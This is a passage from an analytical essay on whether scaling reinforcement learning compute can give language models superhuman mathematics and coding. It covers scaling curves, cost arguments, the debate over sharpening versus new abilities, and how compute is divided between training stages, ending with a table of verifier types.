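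Cheaper tokens help less when someone wants the best available result. METR quotes a 2026 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the price of any fixed level of ability drops dramatically while reaching the frontier keeps getting more expensive. If that continues, price cuts will make superhuman mathematics widely available once it exists, but reaching it will still take more compute.

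Training the next model on the results of long searches could do more, because the compute for those searches is used once rather than again for each question. A model might need a million attempts to find one correct proof. If training on that proof and others like it raises the next model's chance of success on similar problems to one in a hundred, the next such proof takes about a hundred attempts. Barnett suspected that something like this had already happened with Grok-3. He still expected companies to keep dividing compute about equally between developing models and serving users, since long reasoning makes both more valuable.

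The measurements by McFadyen and colleagues partly support this reply. On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting a budget into ten separate runs, as we would expect if they now solve on the first try problems that older models solved by luck. Larger base models or better training could have had the same effect. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, newer models solved more problems, and solved them more consistently, but the number of tokens they needed per solved problem did not clearly fall.

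## Whether reinforcement learning keeps improving with compute

Long chains of thought help a model only if it has learned to use them, and developers teach that skill with RL. The argument's second premise is that more RL compute keeps making the model better. In public experiments, the gains are regular enough to predict, but they level off well below a perfect score in the longest runs. Getting past that level may take a bigger model, longer attempts or a better method, and a developer can get only some of these by adding chips.

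### The S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the same kind of curve to many RL runs. It relates R, the share of attempts that a model gets right, to C, the compute spent on RL:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)ᴮ)

- R₀ is the pass rate when RL begins.
- A is the ceiling, a pass rate that the curve approaches but never reaches.
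- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, A − R₀.
- B is the steepness. A larger B squeezes the gain into a narrower range of compute.

If a model has R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), its pass rate can rise by at most 0.4. After 10,000 GPU-hours, it has made half of that gain, so its pass rate is 0.40. After 100,000, the gain is 0.4 / 1.1 and the pass rate is 0.56. After a million, the gain is 0.4 / 1.01 and the pass rate rounds to 0.60. Any amount of further compute would add less than half a percentage point.

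This curve looks log-linear for a long stretch. The pass rate rises by 16 points between 1,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours, and by another 16 between 10,000 and 100,000. Extending the line from there to a million GPU-hours would give a pass rate of 0.73, which is above the ceiling.

The log-linear trends that companies report for RL could therefore be the middle of an S-curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears too late for most groups to reach with their compute, and that several of them fit a log-linear law instead. Both kinds of curve matched the measured runs almost perfectly. Their predictions were highly reliable up to twice the measured compute in mathematics, but varied more for coding and planning. Forecasters discuss scaling RL a thousandfold, which is far beyond that range.

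The slope at any point is proportional to (R − R₀) × (A − R), the gain already made multiplied by the gain still to come. In the example, doubling compute adds 3 points at 1,000 GPU-hours, nearly 7 at 10,000 and less than 2 at 100,000. Measurements from very early or very late in a run therefore make RL look less effective than it is in between, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns.

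Early in training, the model fails every attempt at many problems, and late in training it succeeds at every attempt at many. It learns nothing in either case, which may explain the shape of the curve. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives a three-phase curve from a simplified mathematical model of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. The derived curve fits the rewards of three language models fairly well, so saturation seems to be part of how this kind of training works rather than an accident of one experiment.

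### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of these problems and regularly measured the model's pass rate on them, with 16 attempts at each. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, so at least three quarters of the compute went into finding and checking the method.

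The S-curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the second half of the run followed the curve closely. A fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours for a larger model, Meta's Llama-4 Scout, predicted the results up to 45,000. The margin of error for a ceiling was about 0.02, based on three repeated runs.

The forecast depended heavily on the choice of curve. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, the usual form for pre-training, to the first half of the longest run. It gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that enough compute would solve every problem. Leaving out a little more of the early data lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74. The actual run levelled off near 0.65, so a forecaster using the wrong formula could have overestimated the gains from more compute even with good data.

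Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, including a fix for a rounding problem. During RL, one program generates the model's attempts and another updates its parameters, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training formula uses the ratio of those probabilities, so small errors distort what the model learns. Using more precise numbers in the last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Without that change, adding chips would not have raised performance above 0.52. Newer versions of the training formula also raised the ceiling by a large margin.

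Other changes mostly affected how fast the model improved. In one set-up, the chips generating attempts kept working while other chips updated the model. This reduced idle time, and the model reached about the same ceiling with much less compute. Different ways of averaging and rescaling the rewards made little difference to the ceiling.

Which changes matter also depends on what is already in place. When the researchers combined the best options and then removed them one at a time, the ceiling stayed within about 0.02, and the main loss was speed. A laboratory apparently needs a sound method but can do without any particular part of it. But an unsound method can fail outright. The study's starting version, for example, became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours because too many attempts grew so long that the software had to cut them off.

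Developers can also raise the ceiling by using compute for something other than a longer run. Allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, as did processing more problems in each training step. The biggest gain came from using a larger model, which passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute used for the smaller one. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. More steps in the same run bring a model closer to a fixed ceiling, but a new run with a bigger model and longer attempts can have a higher ceiling. The bigger model also needs more pre-training.

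All these ceilings apply to one set of problems. In this study, using more compute meant repeating the same problems, whereas a company can switch to harder ones as its model improves. The 0.645 ceiling therefore doesn't establish a limit on what RL can do in mathematics.

### Other measurements of RL scaling

Three other studies test different parts of the premise. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares models of very different sizes. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines how a developer should divide a fixed amount of RL compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) uses small networks trained to play video games, which made it possible to test predictions at a hundred times the original compute.

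| Study | Models and tasks | What the researchers varied | How performance improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khatri and colleagues | An 8-billion-parameter model and a larger one; mathematics, some code | Training method and length | S-curve with a ceiling |
| Tan and colleagues | Models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters; mathematics | Model size and reuse of problems | Errors shrink by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in compute |
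| Cheng and colleagues | Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters; mathematics | Attempts per problem, problems per step, number of steps | S-curves that depend on the number of attempts per problem |
| Zheng and colleagues | Game-playing networks; Starpilot and Craftax | Network size, batch size and learning rate | Skill rating rises by a constant amount for each tenfold increase in compute |

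Tan and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers, L, follows log L = −k × log C + E, where C is compute, k measures how efficiently the model learns and E is a constant. If k were 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the errors by about a fifth, from 50% to 40% to 32%. Under this formula, the errors keep shrinking towards zero without reaching a plateau. But Khatri and colleagues got the same misleading result when they fitted a power law to the first half of their run. Tan and colleagues describe their measurements as coming from a phase of rapid improvement, so their runs probably ended too early to show a plateau.

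Their comparison of model sizes is more informative. Larger models learned more efficiently, but k, the measure of that efficiency, grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. With a small compute budget, the 32-billion-parameter model even beat the 72-billion one, because each of its training steps took less compute. The formula, fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters, predicted the largest model's learning efficiency well. Meta's Llama 3 models followed the same kind of curve but ended lower, so the base model still mattered after the same RL. The largest Llama model got about 50% right, compared with 59% for the largest model in the main series, Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

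RL training on mathematics raised scores on easy and hard mathematics tests but barely changed them on coding and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A developer who wants superhuman performance in both mathematics and coding would therefore have to use RL on both, at least at this scale.

Cheng and colleagues spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on the question of allocation. In their experiments,

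compute = problems per step × attempts per problem × number of steps

Training with few attempts per problem improved results quickly and then plateaued, while training with more attempts kept improving them for longer. So a developer who only adds training steps to an old set-up will see diminishing returns sooner than necessary. On problems that the base model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget up to 512, and 2,048 did no better. On problems that it solved at most once in 16 attempts, the best number was smaller, because many of the extra attempts went to problems that the model never solved.

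The number of training problems also mattered. Making 512 attempts per problem worked well with 6,000 problems, but with only 500 problems the model overfitted, getting better at the problems it had trained on and worse at new ones. Tan and colleagues saw no harm from going through the same problems up to 25 times, but clear overfitting at 100. These experiments suggest that a plateau can come from having too few problems, as well as from the base model or the method.

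By contrast, the games Starpilot and Craftax generate new levels automatically and cannot run out of them. Zheng and colleagues rated their agents with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players, by comparing how well two agents did on the same levels. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, enough for an agent to beat its predecessor on about four levels in five. At ten times the compute used to fit the trend, the predicted win rates were off by about 6 percentage points. At a hundred times, the agents in both games kept improving but scored about 80 rating points less than predicted, an error of 11 percentage points in the win rate.

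Unlike a percentage, an Elo score has no maximum, so it can keep rising. That difference doesn't explain the plateau Khatri and colleagues found, which was at 0.645, well below the maximum of 1. A more likely reason the games showed no such limit is that they had an unlimited supply of new levels, although the networks and training methods were also very different.

Progress can be uneven even in a game. In Craftax, a larger network did worse than a smaller one over part of the range. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents were giving up one skill, fighting enemies, as they learned the more rewarding skill of entering a dungeon. Replacing a skill required no extra capacity, and the smaller network could train on more gameplay for the same compute. The researchers doubt that one scaling law holds for every kind of RL task.

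### How much compute RL uses

The compute needed to scale RL further depends on how large a share of training RL already takes. Epoch AI estimates that RL for R1 took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or a fifth of pre-training, but DeepSeek's own figures suggest it took less. Khatri and colleagues report that RL for R1-Zero, a sister model, took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or 3.75% of the GPU-hours used for pre-training.

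An H800 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 100,000 hours at full speed would give 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. RL runs far below full speed because generating text uses the chips inefficiently. In a later analysis of training costs, Epoch AI assumed that RL achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. At those rates, R1-Zero's RL took between 2 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly a tenth of the estimate for R1. R1-Zero and R1 are different models, but they share a base model, and the gap suggests that the earlier estimate was several times too high. The assumed rates also mean that one FLOP of RL takes about twice as much chip time as one FLOP of pre-training.

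OpenAI has published less. Epoch AI thinks the tenfold increase in training compute from o1 to o3 was almost certainly an increase in RL compute. If R1 was a fair guide to o1, and Epoch AI's estimate for R1 was right, o3 used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL. Using the lower estimate for R1, o3 used less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Either amount was small compared with the largest training runs of the time, which used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

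This gap allowed RL compute to grow much faster than training compute as a whole. If it kept growing as fast as it did from o1 to o3, it would increase a thousandfold in a year, so Epoch AI expected it to catch up with the largest training runs by 2026. Starting with a tenth as much RL compute would delay this by only three to five months, the time needed for one more tenfold increase.

Slower compute growth after that would not necessarily slow progress equally. Epoch AI pointed out that better data and methods might have caused most of the early gains. If compute caused them, however, progress would slow considerably. On OpenAI's charts, a tenfold increase in RL compute added about 16 percentage points on the AIME. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, the score would therefore rise by about 48 points a year until it neared its maximum. If RL compute grew only fourfold a year, as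 total training compute does, the score would rise by about 10 points a year.

### Toby Ord's case against scaling RL

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argued that RL improves models little for the compute it uses, and had looked efficient only because companies started with almost no RL compute. He began with OpenAI's two charts for o1. In the RL chart, a hundredfold increase in compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the 60-point gain from the same increase in test-time compute.

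A chart for o3 showed a similar slope, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. If a tenfold increase in RL compute raises accuracy half as much as a tenfold increase in test-time compute, it has the same effect as increasing test-time compute by a factor of √10, or about 3. Matching a hundredfold increase in test-time compute would then take 10,000 times more RL compute.

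Comparisons between models gave similar results. On two benchmarks, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as its successor GPT-5 to get the same score. This fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but Ord assumed that figure.

To compare RL with pre-training, he used estimates that 100 times more training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more test-time compute. By those estimates, the same improvement would take a million times more RL. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training, so one more step of that size through RL alone would need that millionfold increase.

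Ord had already described a possible cause in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in RL it may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds only one time in a hundred, the result provides about 0.08 bits on average, because failure was already almost certain. Ord estimated that the switch to RL cut the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

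His argument about cost needs only simple arithmetic. Let r be spending on RL divided by spending on pre-training. Ten times more RL then multiplies the total training budget by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

When r is 0.01, a tenfold increase in RL spending raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pre-training. A company could therefore pay about 9% more for training and get an improvement that would otherwise require tripling the cost of every answer. When RL costs as much as pre-training, r is 1, and the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pre-training, a factor of 5.5. As r increases further, the factor approaches ten.

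Ord thought the industry was close to this point. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its model Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. xAI had trained it on 200,000 chips. Ord calculated that another millionfold increase would mean replacing each chip with five data centres of 200,000 chips. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". After that, most gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which customers pay for with every question.

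### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objected that Ord drew a broad conclusion from little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and each chart had only a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the best method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. Doubling the slope on OpenAI's chart would close the gap Ord measured, since ten times more RL compute would then improve performance as much as ten times more test-time compute.

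Those experiments were small, however. The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, which Grok 4's 200,000 chips could supply in half an hour. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the advantage lasts at their scale. Even if it does, the reply supports the compute argument less than it may seem to, because the steeper slope comes from a better method.

A commenter in the forum discussion of *How well does RL scale* pointed out a flaw in Ord's explanation in terms of information. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training to learn the same thing, its curve would start four tenfold increases in compute later, but each further tenfold increase would add as much as it does in pre-training. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

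Longer attempts could have this effect, since the model is still graded only once per attempt. During R1's training, the average attempt grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If the length of an attempt rises in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute rises with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. A score that gains a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in steps will then gain half as much for each tenfold increase in compute. Ord worked this out in the discussion and agreed that his original explanation did not quite fit.

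A developer could counter the effect by keeping attempts short, but Khatri and colleagues found that longer attempts raise the ceiling, so shorter ones would lower it. The commenter also expected the slope to improve as companies spent more on new problems. While RL was cheap, adding compute was easier than adding data, which may have led to overfitting. He guessed that matching 100 times more pre-training would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL. That is still a large increase, but it is at least a hundred times smaller than Ord's figure of a million.

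Another reply in the same discussion was that RL and test-time compute are not interchangeable. Every model has a level at which longer reasoning stops helping, and RL can raise that level. A newer model may do tasks that an older one cannot do however long it reasons. Epoch AI agreed and cited the long software tasks in METR's tests as examples. Ord's exchange rate therefore applies only where both kinds of compute still improve the score, which excludes many of the tasks that matter most for superhuman performance.

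Ord answered that the newer model still has to write long answers to use its new ability, and those answers cost money. Epoch AI accepted this but doubted that the cost would stay high. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took roughly 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025, and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

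### What happened in 2026

Ord's accounting has held up fairly well. The marketing agency Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports a disclosure by Cursor, which makes coding tools, that it trained its model Composer 1.5 with 20 times as much RL as the previous version, on the same base model, and that this RL used more compute than the base model's pre-training. RL compute must therefore have started at more than 5% of pre-training compute, so the twentyfold increase multiplied total compute by at least 1.9. Another twentyfold increase would multiply it by more than ten.

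Digital Applied extends the claim to frontier laboratories in general, but Cursor is weak evidence for companies that do much larger pre-training runs. Cursor's case and xAI's chart together suggest that RL caught up with pre-training at some companies at about the time Epoch AI had predicted. It is unclear from outside whether RL also caught up at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

It is also unclear whether RL's share *should* keep growing. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) calculates the best way to divide a budget among pre-training, training on worked examples and RL. In its model, pre-training gets the largest share, and the best share for RL first rises with the total budget and then falls. A commenter on Ord's essay argued that companies might still give RL 70% of their compute because some skills can be learned only through RL, even if a smaller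 share would be best for the skills that other training can also teach.

Progress did not slow as the end of cheap scaling might suggest. In January, Kourabi and Patel wrote that the laboratories were still focused on scaling RL compute, and OpenAI's results on open mathematical problems came later that year. Ord had expected progress to slow, but he told commenters that this was not his main claim. He was more concerned that growth in compute would contribute less to progress than before.

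His view that gains would depend on longer reasoning fits the results from 2026 better, since the newest models kept improving on very long attempts. But RL may have made those attempts useful, in which case much of the improvement is still due to RL. Larger budgets, better training methods and new problems also contributed, and the companies have not published the measurements needed to separate these effects.

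## Whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones

RL can only reward solutions that a model has already produced. Some researchers infer that it merely makes a base model's rare successes common, which they call sharpening. The argument's third premise is that RL also gives a model abilities that the base model practically lacked. If RL only sharpens, more RL compute stops helping once the rare successes have become common, and further gains need a better base model.

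In public experiments, reinforcement learning has mostly sharpened existing abilities when small models train on ordinary mathematics problems. The clearest new abilities have appeared on artificial tasks, where the model had already learned the individual steps or the reward gave credit for partial success.

### The Tsinghua result

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University. They compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after RL. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem and compared pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts.

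The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, while its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

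The researchers also followed one model through training. These are its scores on the problems it trained on:

| RL steps | Right on a single attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On new problems of the same kind, single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

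By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's chains of thought solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger one is called distillation. Yue and colleagues won a Best Paper Runner-up Award for the study at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference.

### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

RL can make a model better at one problem and worse at another. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. RL might raise the success rate on A to 90% and lower the rate on B to 0.01%.

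| | Base model | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| B, one attempt | 2% | 0.01% |
| Average, one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| A, 256 attempts | 100% | 100% |
| B, 256 attempts | 99.4% | 2.5% |
| Average, 256 attempts | 99.7% | 51% |

Average accuracy almost triples, yet the base model has the better average from seven attempts onwards.

The model can get worse at B because it uses the same parameters for both problems. If it makes eight attempts at each problem per step, all eight attempts at B fail in 85% of steps, and the model learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, it learns from A at almost every step. If A needs algebra and B needs a geometric construction, the model will increasingly start with algebra on both.

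With 32 attempts per step, all of B's attempts would fail only 52% of the time. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that more attempts per problem reduced interference between problems. Yue and colleagues also got better coverage when they raised the number of attempts from 8 to 32, though the base model still ended up ahead.

### Guesses, short runs and one-in-a-billion successes

A large k could reward lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the answer to a given problem within 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the successful chains of thought for the hardest problems. On a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right. On the AIME, after they removed easily guessed problems, the figure was 5 of 6. Programming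 tests, which a guess almost never passes, showed the same pattern as mathematics. Guessing therefore probably explains little of the result.

The length of training is a more serious objection, since 450 steps on 2,000 problems is a small run. The study's figures also suggest that narrowing isn't inevitable. After 150 steps, a model trained with the RL algorithm Reinforce++ was about half a point ahead of the base model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets. But coverage kept falling in the run that continued to 450 steps, so longer training does not by itself prevent narrowing.

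Model size and subject may matter too. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that the base model overtook the RL-trained one on the AIME at 7 billion parameters but not at 32 billion. On logic puzzles, which are probably rarer in pre-training text, RL expanded coverage at both sizes.

The answer also depends on what it means to say a model "can" solve a problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so any base model would solve every problem with unlimited attempts. But at ten cents per attempt, a solution with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing costs $100 million on average to find. If RL raised that chance to one in a hundred, the average cost would fall to $10. This could still be called sharpening, but for practical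 purposes the model has gained an ability.

Yue and colleagues accept that a base model's success proves nothing if it takes an astronomical number of attempts, but they reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024, which is practical to run. That is a good reply for the problems they tested. It leaves open whether RL can reach solutions that a base model doesn't find in any practical number of attempts. RL can't rely on luck to find them, because a training run with 100 million attempts would have only about a 10% chance of finding a one-in-a-billion solution. It would need some way to approach the solution in smaller steps.

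### Solutions the base model practically never finds

*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, was the first prominent reply to the Tsinghua result. They trained for longer and reported that RL let the model solve some problems it previously could not. Sun, Cao and colleagues write in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) that these gains came on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. They add that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell how RL finds a new strategy.

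Sun and colleagues built a cleaner test from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the puzzles and wrote new ones, so neither could have appeared in a model's pre-training data. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass-or-fail RL therefore had no successes to reward and made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions.

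Training succeeded when researchers warmed the model up with partial credit and then switched back to pass-or-fail rewards. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. In separate tasks that involved simulating bouncing balls, RL-trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of idea.

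Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also controlled the pre-training. They trained a small model from scratch on a made-up language in which, for example, "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder levels, applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens, so the model needs shortcuts that were not in its pre-training, such as going from "bae" straight to "a".

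On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It first got better at the individual rules, and only later combined them into shortcuts that it began to reuse.

The researchers repeated the test on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had to simplify logic circuits. They first taught it the individual steps, but it still rarely solved the circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used a type of shortcut that training had never required.

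This is the best evidence that RL can teach new abilities, but the token limit made the problems hard. With a longer limit, the base models might have solved many of them step by step. RL also depended on what the pre-training data contained. When the data included many contractions but rarely several in a row, RL developed hardly any shortcuts.

For agents that use tools, the evidence supports the same conclusion but is thinner. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that need two searches, the second depending on what the first finds. RL raised the number solved from 77 to 81, gaining five questions and losing one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Supervised training on the same questions lowered the number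 to 73. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect. Its search agents did better in two attempts after RL than the base model did in sixteen, though the Tsinghua group allowed far more attempts than that.

### What RL has added to released models

Abilities like these have rarely shown up in ordinary public models. Yang (2026, *What Outcome RL Buys*) compared 20 released RL-trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. Yang divided the gains into finishing before the token limit, being right more often, and solving problems the starting model had got wrong in eight completed attempts. After subtracting the reverse cases, the newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four problem sets.

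Yang also sampled more answers or read the answers closely to check 144 cases in which only the RL-trained model had solved a physics problem, and only five held up. Two of the five came from ProRL's successor, which had trained for 3,000 steps on data that included science. Longer training may help a little, but among the models with a known number of steps, those trained for longer did not reliably solve more new problems.

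These models had at most 32 billion parameters, and all of them started from models that could already reason at length, often after distillation from a stronger one. That probably left RL less to add. Yang's definition is also strict, because it excludes problems that the starting model never solved but on which it ran out of tokens at least once. Counting those as new would raise the contribution for ProRL's successor to 6.7 points at the token limit used in its training.

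Even when RL adds few new solutions, "sharpening" can be a misleading description of its effect. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model answer 120 AIME problems, but substituted the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, almost the RL-trained model's 19.3%. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%. By contrast, a sampling method that favoured answers to which the base model already gave high probability brought no consistent gain.

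RL had therefore changed a small number of decisions, and the base model could write nearly all the text between them. The mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the RL-trained model alone. Losing coverage is apparently a side effect of common training methods and isn't necessary for higher accuracy. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* supports this, since its modified training objective raised pass@k above the base model's in most of its experiments.

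None of this settles whether RL teaches new abilities to the largest companies' models. OpenAI's models have proved open problems whose solutions weren't in any training text, but outsiders can't run the base models to see how often they would solve the same problems without RL.

### The comparison with AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo had begun by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, started from random play, learned only by playing against itself, and became stronger.

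Reasoning models are comparable to AlphaZero in how they are rewarded, since a proof checker accepts a strange but valid proof just as strange moves can win at Go. AlphaZero also shows the problem with judging a model's abilities by what it could produce in unlimited attempts. A player that chooses moves at random has a tiny chance of playing any possible game, including every game that AlphaZero later won. By that standard, training only made AlphaZero more likely to play games it could already play, yet hardly anyone would say that it learned nothing.

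The comparison with AlphaZero fails at the beginning of training. When two equally bad players meet, one of them still wins, so AlphaZero could learn from its first games, and because it played itself, its opponent improved exactly as fast as it did. A language model that writes random tokens will practically never produce a proof, so it has almost no successes to learn from. Go offers at most 361 moves per turn, whereas a language model typically chooses among more than 100,000 tokens at each of thousands of steps.

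Language models therefore need pre-training to make successes common enough to reward. Yue and colleagues think pre-training then holds them back, because most answers far from what the base model usually writes are nonsense and earn nothing. Partial credit in the *Manufactoria* experiment rewarded progress long before the model could succeed, somewhat as an evenly matched opponent does in Go. Developers would need something similar for hard mathematics, perhaps problems that gradually get harder.

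### Dividing compute between pre-training and RL

Even if RL only makes models more reliable at problems their base models can sometimes solve, developers still have room to improve them. After 450 steps, the Tsinghua model was right on 28.3% of its attempts at new problems, while its base model could solve 69.1% of those problems within 256 attempts. More RL could in principle close much of that gap, but six RL algorithms each left more than 40 points of it, so closing it may take a better method as well as more compute.

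*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* gives the best public estimate of how to divide compute between pre-training and RL. It covers 36 combinations of the two in small chess models, which learned from human games and then from puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely.

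According to a formula fitted to these runs, the best share of compute for RL is about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. If a developer's total compute grew tenfold while RL's share rose from 20% to 28%, RL compute would grow 14-fold and pre-training compute 9-fold. Models with more pre-training also improved faster during RL, and this held for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. These models are tiny, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models.

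Two other studies help predict when RL will be worth its cost. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains at 128 attempts only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the problems were hard for the model but within reach. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that base models with higher pass@k also had higher pass@k after RL. A developer can therefore use little compute to estimate how well RL will work by sampling the base model many times beforehand.

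The best division also depends on what the model is for. The chess shares were chosen to maximise accuracy on a single attempt, which is what most users care about. Extra pre-training often helped more than extra RL when the goal was to solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. A laboratory looking for proofs can run thousands of attempts and use a proof checker to find one that works, so it should spend more on pre-training than single-attempt scores suggest. The forecasters who expected a thousandfold increase in RL spending to be enough left out much of the cost, because the base model has to grow as well.

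## Whether there are enough checkable problems and reliable verifiers

Longer RL runs need problems that the model solves some of the time and verifiers that detect when it has succeeded. The argument's fourth premise is that mathematics and coding have enough of both. These fields have more than most, but passing any of the usual verifiers is weaker evidence of a correct solution than people tend to assume. More compute compensates for some verifier errors and makes others worse.

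### What a pass proves

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | Main cost | How it goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer matching | The final answer agrees with a stored one | Someone must already know the answer | Rejects right answers in unfamiliar forms; ignores faulty reasoning |
| Unit tests | The code gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Writing the tests and running the code safely | Accepts code that fails on other inputs |
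| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Translating the problem and its proof | Accepts proofs of mis-stated theorems |
| Model as judge | Another model approves of the answer | Running a second model on the attempts | Accepts stock phrases or empty answers |

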